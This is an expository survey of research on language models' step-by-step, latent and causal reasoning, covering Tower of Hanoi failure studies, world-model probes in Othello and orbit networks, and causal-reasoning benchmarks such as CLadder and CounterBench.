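The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

Although the solution is long, each move is easy to find. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On every even-numbered turn, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A player who knows this rule and can see the pegs never has to plan ahead, so the puzzle mainly tests whether someone can apply a simple rule many times without a mistake.

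### Where accuracy collapsed

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

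In Checker Jumping, the player swaps red and blue checkers along a line. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The standard models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, Claude already failed with three actors and three agents, which takes only 11 moves.

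Two other results seemed harder to explain as ordinary slips. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Putting the solution method in the prompt also did not improve accuracy on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. This second result matters most for the claim about sequential reasoning, because the models only had to follow a method they had been given.

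### Impossible crossings, output limits and programs

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's clearest objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They removed these cases from a revised version and pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved.

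In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with boats for two or four people, even when 100 pairs had to cross in the larger boat. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy at any size, because one pair can stay on board and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The hardest cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, which have much shorter solutions, so a long answer is not enough to make a model fail.

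Lawsen also argues that the models reached their output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit can fit the full list of moves for twelve disks but not thirteen. However, the models were already failing at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short without being forced to by the limit, and cites one model's statement that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

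Output length could explain missing moves but not illegal ones. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks, and came within the first 100 or so moves with ten. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also removed most of the length problem by asking for a few moves at a time, each time from the current position. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did badly from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

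Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Most of the programs were correct, though there were few trials. The models could evidently reproduce the method, or at least a standard program for it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration. A program is the better answer for someone who needs the solution, but a computer carries out the steps, so the program doesn't show whether the model could have done so.

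A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows one such failure. Qwen3-4B, a small open model answering without extended reasoning, had to move seven disks. It began correctly, but on move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It should have moved the smallest disk, as on every odd-numbered move. The model continued with invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had reached the last peg. Seven disks take at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six.

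### How small errors add up

A model can fail a long puzzle even if it rarely makes a mistake. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and mistakes are independent, its chance of making 1,023 correct moves in a row is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. The same reliability gives the following results for other numbers of disks:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
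| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A fall from 97% to 2% therefore does not have to mean that the model has lost its grasp of the method.

But the simple formula does not fit the Apple results well. If every move had the same risk of error, a first mistake around move 40 would suggest a risk of about 1 in 40. Claude would then solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but it almost always solved it. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

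Random sampling did not explain all the mistakes either. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness switched off. Its accuracy at eight disks fell from 18.2% to zero.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant risk per token fits poorly, and propose a different formula. They assume that attention is always slightly off, and that on repetitive tasks these small deviations push the network's final vector further off course as the text grows. The model writes a wrong token once the deviation passes a threshold. If a task has length c, the probability of a fully correct answer is

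γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which the model could go wrong, and Γ and γ are the complete and incomplete gamma functions. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares it, for r = 0.0001, with a constant risk chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
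| Raju and Netrapalli's formula | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |
| Same risk at every step | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |

Under the new formula, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, which looks like a collapse even though the model has not switched to a worse method. The researchers tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts and three reasoning models. It fitted most of the results closely, deviated in some cases, and failed completely in one. They inferred the cause from accuracy alone, without examining the models' vectors, and a version in which deviations at different positions are independent fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence for gradual error than for this particular account of attention.

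Models also rarely correct their own mistakes. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Their first answers were, on average, about 43 percentage points less accurate on the longest procedures than on the shortest. Counting correct answers that appeared later in the output made almost no difference.

### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors cause the collapse, correcting them at every step should prevent it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for a 20-disk puzzle using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write long reasoning before it answers.

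An ordinary program called the model separately for each move. Each prompt contained only the rules, a method for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model wrote the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed that position to the next call.

For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case for voting. The right answer then gets k votes ahead first with probability

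pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct 99.9% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in 1,048,575 moves is therefore about 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of a perfect solution would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

This calculation assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent. If the model got a certain position wrong every time, more votes would not correct the mistake. In two runs on the same 10,000 random moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times.

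The program also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The model's error rate was about 1 in 1,000 for short answers but about 1 in 10 for those over roughly 700 tokens. Discarding confused answers mattered mainly because they tended to cluster at the same few moves. One difficult move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

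Much of this achievement came from outside the model. The researchers supplied the method and divided the task into single moves, and the program kept track of the position and counted the votes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they tested execution rather than the ability to find a strategy. So the result does not show that a language model can carry out a million-step procedure alone.

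GPT-4.1 mini applied the rule very reliably when it had to make only one move from a position stated in the prompt, and its error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. This suggests that the earlier failures came mainly from difficulty keeping the position accurate over a long text, rather than difficulty understanding the rule. Short stages alone may not be enough, however, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when it had to produce several moves at a time without voting.

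### Whether the written steps do the work

In Meyerson and colleagues' system, the written position must affect the next move, because the only other record of earlier progress is the previous move. The position also fits easily through the token bottleneck. Each of the 20 disks is on one of three pegs, so the position takes about 32 bits to encode, which two tokens could carry in principle.

Within a single chain of thought, the model can also use vectors from earlier positions, and it may have computed an answer before it writes any reasoning, in which case the text might have little effect. We have already seen two mismatches between a model's text and how it reached its answer. Claude described the school method for 36 + 59 after using another one, and models that Dziri and colleagues trained often reached correct products after writing incorrect steps.

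*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) cites Turpin and colleagues, who showed that a misleading feature of a prompt can influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. It also cites Zaman and Srivastava, who found that hints missing from the written reasoning can still influence the answer through that reasoning. A model can therefore use its chain of thought to reach an answer even when the text leaves out some of the reasons for that answer.

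One way to test whether a model uses its written steps is to replace them. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a model the steps from a different problem, and its answer changed 95% of the time. The model did not ignore the text, but only 30% of the replacements pushed it towards the other problem's answer, so part of the effect may have come from irrelevant text confusing the model.

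Dura and colleagues looked for the model components that carry the effect of written steps. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, simple math word problems with and without a chain of thought. They then copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the run with steps into the run without them, just before the model answered. Copying one head's output had no meaningful effect, but copying several together made the predictions more like those of the run with steps. Inserting random vectors instead did not have this effect.

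Vectors from a different problem also had a weaker effect, so some of what these heads carry is probably general, such as a signal that the model has finished reasoning, rather than an intermediate result. The experiment tested only one model, with half a billion parameters, and only reasoning prompted by an example. Models trained to reason at length may use the reasoning they write out differently.

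Meaningless filler tokens helped Claude Opus 4.5 multiply, and Dura and colleagues cite similar work by Pfau and colleagues, who found that extra tokens can let a network do hidden computation. A longer answer alone is therefore not evidence that the words matter. A convincing test must compare real steps with filler of the same length, as well as with no steps.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that the number of reasoning tokens Gemini 3.0 Pro used on block-stacking problems grew in proportion to the number of logical steps. Its performance also stayed high when the researchers disguised the problems. They suggest that the model searches through the stacks one block at a time, using its text as working memory. This fits the results, but they present it as a hypothesis because a token count does not show what the model did with each token.

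### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some developers avoid the token bottleneck by training models to feed vectors back as input instead of writing words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tested whether such a model carries out the steps in order.

The model was trained with CODI, a method in which one network learns to do a task in two ways. As the teacher, it writes every intermediate result, while as the student it produces six vectors and then the answer. Training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer to match the teacher's, but does not specify what each of the six vectors should contain.

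The network starts with the first number in a sequence. At each step, it multiplies the current result by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the numbers 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5. The second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21, which is the answer.

On two-step problems, a three-layer network computed the intermediate result, 5 in this example. Liang and Pan could read it from all six vectors. To test whether the network used it, they changed the second input number and then restored the original internal vectors at particular positions. Restoring them at the marker just before the six vectors recovered every correct answer. Restoring the first vector recovered about 80%, and restoring the second recovered about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring any of the later vectors had no effect. When they stopped the answer position from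 reading any of the six vectors or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%.

Unlike the other inputs, the last number went directly from the question to the answer position, where the network combined it with the intermediate result. The network therefore performed the first step before or during its latent reasoning, but the second only when it answered.

With three steps, the researchers found both intermediate results. With four or more, they could usually find only the last one or two. A network might keep earlier results in a form that their methods cannot read, but Liang and Pan offer another explanation based on the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible values, so this step erases most of the information about earlier results, and multiplying by 0 erases all of it. A network can therefore often get the right answer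 from the last few inputs alone.

This shortcut is much less useful when the divisor is prime, because multiplying by anything except 0 then keeps different results different, so the answer depends on all the earlier steps. With prime divisors, accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step computation largely disappeared. The network thus seemed to work step by step on short problems but not on the longer ones, where doing so mattered most. However, the network was very small, was trained in one particular way, and had only six vectors to work with.

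Chang and colleagues studied latent reasoning in models with up to eight billion parameters and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that a simple mathematical mapping of the latent vectors could closely approximate the vectors for written steps. Small changes to an early vector, chosen to make the correct answer more likely, altered 21.5% to 24.1% of the answers.

Their other results suggest that the models often did not need these vectors. Removing all of them changed only 10.7% of the answers. Replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for written steps.

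### Mathematical scores and machine-checked proofs

Yuan and colleagues took low mathematics scores from early 2026 as a sign of intrinsic difficulty. They cite GPT-5.2 Pro's 29.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard research-level problems, and Gemini 3 Pro's 23.44% on MathArena Apex, which includes difficult combinatorics problems.

Such scores describe particular models at one time, so a low score does not establish a limit of the architecture. It also does not show why a model failed, since the model might never have found the right idea, or might have found one and made a mistake carrying it out.

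A correct final answer can come from a wrong argument. Machine-checked proofs are stronger evidence of correct reasoning, because a program verifies that each step follows from the earlier ones. Language models can write such proofs in Lean, a language designed for this kind of checking.

A valid Lean proof is an exact symbolic argument, even though the model that wrote it computes with continuous vectors. When a program has verified every step, it is hard to argue that language models can't produce long chains of correct inferences. But a checker can also reject faulty attempts, much as Meyerson and colleagues' program rejected faulty moves. We can't tell from the finished proof how many attempts failed, or whether the model applied a general rule at each step or combined many partial rules, as Llama3-8B does in arithmetic.

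## Reasoning about cause and effect

Causal questions, such as whether a drug cures a disease, concern what would happen if someone acted differently. A proof checker can't answer them because it only confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises. Pearl argues that a system trained only to predict its data can't answer them either, and he makes this objection precise by distinguishing three levels of question.

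### Three levels in one hospital

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

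The first level, association, concerns which things tend to occur together. Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones (58% versus 72%). Pearl writes the 58% figure as P(recovery | treatment).

The second level, intervention, concerns what would happen if someone set the treatment, regardless of how doctors normally choose it. Pearl writes this as P(recovery | do(treatment)). Treatment helps the severe and the mild alike, and the treated do worse overall only because most of them were severely ill to begin with. To correct for this, one weights each group's recovery rate by its share of all patients, rather than its share of the treated:

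P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(recovery | treatment, s)

Here s is the severity. Treating everyone would give 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%, and treating nobody would give 60%.

The sum is easy, but it gives the right answer only if severity comes before treatment. Suppose the first row instead contained patients with a complication that the treatment can cause. A hospital that treated half its patients at random could produce the same table if 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients developed the complication. In that hospital, the treatment would cause recovery to fall from 72% to 58%, the opposite of its effect in the first hospital, even though their records are identical.

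The third level, counterfactuals, concerns cases that have already happened, such as whether a severely ill patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it. Suppose a perfect randomized trial shows that 50 in 100 such patients recover with treatment and 40 in 100 without. The treatment might save 10 and harm nobody, in which case 40 of the 50 would have recovered anyway. Or it might save 50 and harm the 40 who would have recovered without it, in which case none of the 50 would have recovered untreated. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, so even with a perfect trial, the probability that the patient would have recovered without treatment could be anything from 0 to 80%.

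To narrow down what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and from background factors. One infers the patient's background factors from what happened, changes the treatment in the equations, and recomputes the result.

### The board behind the moves

A system that can answer questions about interventions needs some model of the process that produced its data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello to test whether a network trained only on sequences builds such a model. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

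The network, Othello-GPT, is an eight-layer transformer that receives a list of moves, each a single token such as C4, and predicts a legal next move. Nobody gave it the rules or the relative positions of the squares, such as C4 being below B4. The list doesn't include which discs change colour, so the network has to keep track of the board, or find some substitute for it, to work out the legal moves.

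After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then tried to read the board from the network's vectors. The simplest kind of probe, which only weights and adds up the numbers in a vector, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so its low error depended on what the network had learned in training.

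The simpler probe failed because it was trained to distinguish black discs from white ones. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Othello-GPT represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a direction that stands for black on one turn stands for white on the next. This encoding suits the task because the rules are the same for both players.

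To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted a vector until the probe's output showed one disc as having changed colour. They repeated the edit in every later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the old board. The edits changed the network's predictions to match the new position. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, achieved nearly perfect control with simpler edits along directions found with linear probes.

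*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found that many of the network's neurons follow compact rules of the game, while some of the computation is spread over many units. As with Llama's arithmetic, the network may compute the board by combining many partial rules, even if the result looks like the work of one procedure.

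Othello-GPT still clearly shows that next-token prediction can yield more than a list of which tokens follow which. However, its training data were unusually helpful for learning cause and effect. Each move is an action that changes the board, and a program chose the moves at random, much as a trial assigns treatments at random. The hospital's doctors instead chose whom to treat based on what they saw in the patients.

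### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

Astronomers could predict the planets' positions before they could explain them. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse, and Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns the law of force behind them.

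Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems outside its training data (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

The researchers then trained the network further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if the network already represented the forces, but its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. The researchers also gave these predictions to a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which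 does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with Othello. They assigned each board a random label, fine-tuned networks on a few examples, and checked whether move sequences that lead to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. The trained transformer was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84 for the other.

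When researchers fine-tuned networks of another design, Mamba, to write out the board, the networks often got squares wrong. But the legal moves on the wrong board often matched those on the real one. The researchers suggest that networks learn just enough about the board to find the legal moves. This is compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT, because a network may use a board while playing and still not use it when learning something new.

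### Replies about tokens and fine-tuning

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. As in the modular addition network, the tokens started as random vectors, so the network had to learn that interval 3,500 lies next to 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The points of a circular orbit appeared in its vectors as four blurred clouds. The network could hardly work out a force that depends on distance when its vectors represented distances wrongly.

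They trained new transformers on plain coordinates instead, with some random noise added so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions visible | Reading the force (R²) | Reading the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network continued a curve, as Kepler did, when it had a long context, and calculated a force, as Newton did, when the context was short. The long context gave better predictions, so ordinary training does not favor calculating the force.

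The ellipse of a planet's orbit lets us predict where the planet will go as long as nothing disturbs it. A law of force also lets us predict what would happen if the sun lost half its mass, which is the kind of question about interventions that belongs to Pearl's second level.

The experiment is a weaker answer to Vafa and colleagues than it may seem. A network given only two positions has to compute how the planet's velocity will change, and that change is proportional to the force. The sun's pull also had the same strength in every simulated system, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues read the force with probes, which does not test whether a network would use it in a new task.

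Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that testing a network by fine-tuning it destroyed the representations the test was meant to detect. Fine-tuning changes the network, so a failure afterwards may not show what the network represented before. They instead left the trained networks unchanged and used only simple probes. In tests on orbits and fluids, the probes recovered physical quantities with correlations above 0.90 in some cases, while tests that altered the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

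In their repeat of the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This fits the original results fairly well, because three of the five strange laws contain a mass but no distance. It is harder to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that the original network had only a crude map of positions.

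Neither reply solves the practical problem. People normally fine-tune such a network before using it for a new physics task, and the knowledge is of little use if fine-tuning erases it.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models' apparent successes at causal reasoning come from the many statements about causes in their training text. If many documents include the statement that altitude affects temperature, a model can learn that the words for altitude, cause and temperature occur together in that order. The researchers describe this with a meta SCM, a structural causal model whose variables are themselves facts about other causal models. Text contains correlations between such facts, so a model can recite the right answer by association alone. They conjecture that this happens whenever a language model gets causal inference right,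 though their tests suggested that the models of the time were poor even at this kind of recitation.

Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan took a more favourable view in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). They found that GPT-4 could usually identify which of two named variables causes the other, and argued that this ability is valuable in its own right. Causal analysis normally relies on an expert to specify, for example, that severity comes before treatment. A language model trained on enough medical text could supply that information, which the hospital's table does not contain.

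These positions are closer than they sound. Most people also learned that smoking causes cancer by reading or hearing it, not by running a trial. Recalling a cause is different from reasoning about causes, but a person who recalls that severity affects treatment can then work out the 70%, a figure that appears in no textbook. If the parrot conjecture is right, language models will fail at this second step when the variables are invented and they have no memorized answer to recite.

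### Causes from correlations alone

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems. In each one, the model is given a list of which variables correlate and must judge whether a causal conclusion follows.

For example, suppose that A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Does A cause C? Assume that there are no hidden causes and that no correlations cancel out by coincidence. A and B would correlate if C caused both of them, or if one of them caused the other through C. The only remaining possibility is that A and B both cause C, so the answer is yes.

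Correlations can therefore settle some causal questions, given suitable assumptions, but not the hospital's. Severity, treatment and recovery all correlate with one another, so there is no independence among them that could rule out any causal explanation.

Early language models did badly on Corr2Cause. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues improved five models' results by guiding them through the PC algorithm, a standard method for such problems. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the links that the independences rule out, and then works out which way the remaining links must point. The researchers gave the model one step at a time and included its earlier answers in the next prompt.

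The improvement persisted when the variables' names and the wording changed, which is evidence that the models weren't simply reciting memorized answers. But the researchers supplied the procedure, as in the Tower of Hanoi program that prompted for one move at a time, so the result doesn't show that the models would have found the steps themselves, only that they could carry them out.

### A benchmark with shortcuts

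CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program generates a causal graph and a question about it, computes the yes-or-no answer, and uses a template to put the question into English. Because the program can always produce new questions, a model cannot have memorized them all.

Scores have risen steeply since then. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested a series of models on 9,866 generated questions. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, barely better than guessing, while recent OpenAI models that reason in writing scored over 90%.

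Replacing ordinary nouns with nonsense words made no difference to GPT-5.5's performance on CLadder's published questions. With written reasoning, it scored 94.1% on the nonsense-word questions and 95.2% on questions whose causes contradict common sense. Taken at face value, these results refute the parrot conjecture.

Clarke and colleagues argue that these results should not be taken at face value, because a model can answer many of the questions without causal reasoning. Questions about the effect of a treatment often give the outcome rates without and with it. Comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer. This shortcut would fail in the hospital example, where the treatment works even though the rate is lower with it (58%) than without it (72%), but the generator rarely produces such cases.

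To measure how well shortcuts alone could perform, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, using only surface features such as question length, the first two probabilities and whether certain words appear. It scored 87%. CLadder's questions have also been public since 2023, so commercial models may have learned the same shortcuts in training. Four open models initially scored 52 to 64%, and all exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 examples.

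This is good reason to distrust the overall scores. But the separate results for each type of question, which Clarke and colleagues also publish, do not support their conclusion that shortcuts are the most likely explanation:

| | All questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct answer | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
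| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

Collider bias is a false link between two independent causes that appears when one looks only at cases where their shared effect occurred. CLadder's questions about it have the easiest shortcut, since the answer is "no" if the question asks whether one variable affects the other and "yes" if it asks whether it does not. A model that had learned the patterns in how the questions were generated should get these right, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got about 30% of them wrong.

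On deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules link the variables without randomness, the random forest did no better than guessing, while both reasoning models scored over 93%. The forest's shortcuts therefore cannot explain the models' scores, though the models may have learned subtler patterns that the forest missed.

### Missing numbers and a missing "hard"

Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the description of the causal graph from the questions, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models may still have been able to infer the graph from the remaining text, since a question that states recovery rates for treated and untreated severe patients suggests which variables matter.

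When the researchers removed probabilities that the calculation needs, the models' accuracy fell to between 61 and 71%, still above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers argue that a model that performed the calculation would fall to 50%, but that standard is too strict. A person who had to answer yes or no without the numbers would use common sense about the story, and for some of CLadder's graphs the answer follows from the graph alone. The drop in accuracy also shows that the models had been using the numbers.

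GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in every run, but after the researchers deleted the single token "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong nearly every time. It answered an almost identical question correctly only 8% of the time, even with nothing deleted. Marcus complained of the same unpredictability in GPT-2. However, the questions ask for an overall probability, which belongs to the level of association and requires two multiplications and a sum. GPT-5.2 gets 75% of them right when it answers directly and 99% when it reasons in writing, so its errors may come from doing the arithmetic in a single pass.

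The most damaging evidence comes from a second benchmark, *CounterBench* (2025), which contains counterfactual questions about variables with abstract names. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes the original results as nearly random, and scores have not improved since. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, every commercial model, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with written reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

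If these scores measure causal reasoning, the models' success on CLadder does not carry over to a closely related test. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do equally badly here, which is odd because GPT-3.5 is at chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals and GPT-5.6 Sol gets 93% of them right. The low scores may instead come from the prompt's request for a one-word answer, or from the models interpreting the questions differently from the people who wrote the answers. A few worked solutions from the models would help decide between these explanations.

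Programs allow a cleaner test of counterfactual reasoning, because the correct answer can be checked by running the program again with a different input. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) lists a benchmark called Executable Counterfactuals, which poses counterfactual questions as code and math problems.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent which makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their proof shows how an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

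In the hospital example, suppose that everyone receives the treatment and an agent makes an even bet on whether a patient will recover. The experimenter changes the environment so that a random share q of patients cannot recover. The chance of recovery is now (1 − q) × 70%, so a good agent bets on recovery until this falls below 50%, at q = 29%. An agent that had confused association with intervention would use 58% instead of 70% and switch at q = 14%. If the agent switches at 29%, the experimenter can calculate that it acts as if treatment leads to 70% recovery. By making enough other changes, the experimenter can work out the remaining probabilities and which variables affect which.

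The theorem has several assumptions:

- A causal graph with a finite set of values for each variable describes the environment, and the changes are interventions on those variables or random mixtures of them.
- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the variables that the reward depends on. A bet meets this condition, whereas prescribing a treatment does not.
- No single decision is best in every environment. Otherwise an agent could be robust by always doing the same thing.
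- The agent chooses the best decision after every change in the range. If it falls slightly short, the observer can recover only an approximate model.

Even then, the result covers all environments except rare ones where the probabilities balance exactly and hide a cause.

The theorem applies only to agents that are already robust, so it does not show that language models have causal models. A model that reverses its answer when "hard" is removed from "hard-working" is not robust in this sense. The theorem also does not specify what form the causal model takes inside the agent. But it gives a reason to think that no amount of pattern matching would let a system handle every such change without causal knowledge.

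### Limits of data and limits of architecture

The theorem and Pearl's objection don't depend on whether the agent is a transformer. In Pearl's case, this is because no system could distinguish the two hospitals using only their tables. This limit comes from the data, and text relaxes it because it includes reports of experiments. A language model can also produce its own experimental data if it can run a program, change one input and run it again.

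The transformer architecture allows the adjustment for severity, which takes two multiplications and an addition and fits easily into a few layers. With many variables, choosing which ones to adjust for also requires tracing paths through the causal graph. Transformers have trouble learning such searches on large graphs, so a model may fail a causal question for the same reason it fails to solve a maze. Writing out the steps should help in that case, and it raised GPT-5.2's score on Clarke and colleagues' questions from 76.3% to 91.7%.

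The orbit experiments show that transformers can also fail because of how developers present the data and how much of it they show, a third source of failure. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the same kind of orbits as the original one, but gave them coordinates as numbers instead of unrelated tokens. The force became easy to read from these transformers only when they could see no more than two positions. These choices determined whether the network learned an ellipse or a force, even though the laws of motion and the network's basic design stayed the same.

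## How far experiments on a network's internals can be trusted

Much of the evidence for ordered steps and symbol-like roles in transformers comes from experiments in which researchers edit a vector inside the network and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general method based on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and matching interventions on the two always give matching outputs. "Causal" here refers to what happens inside the network, not to knowledge of causes in the world.

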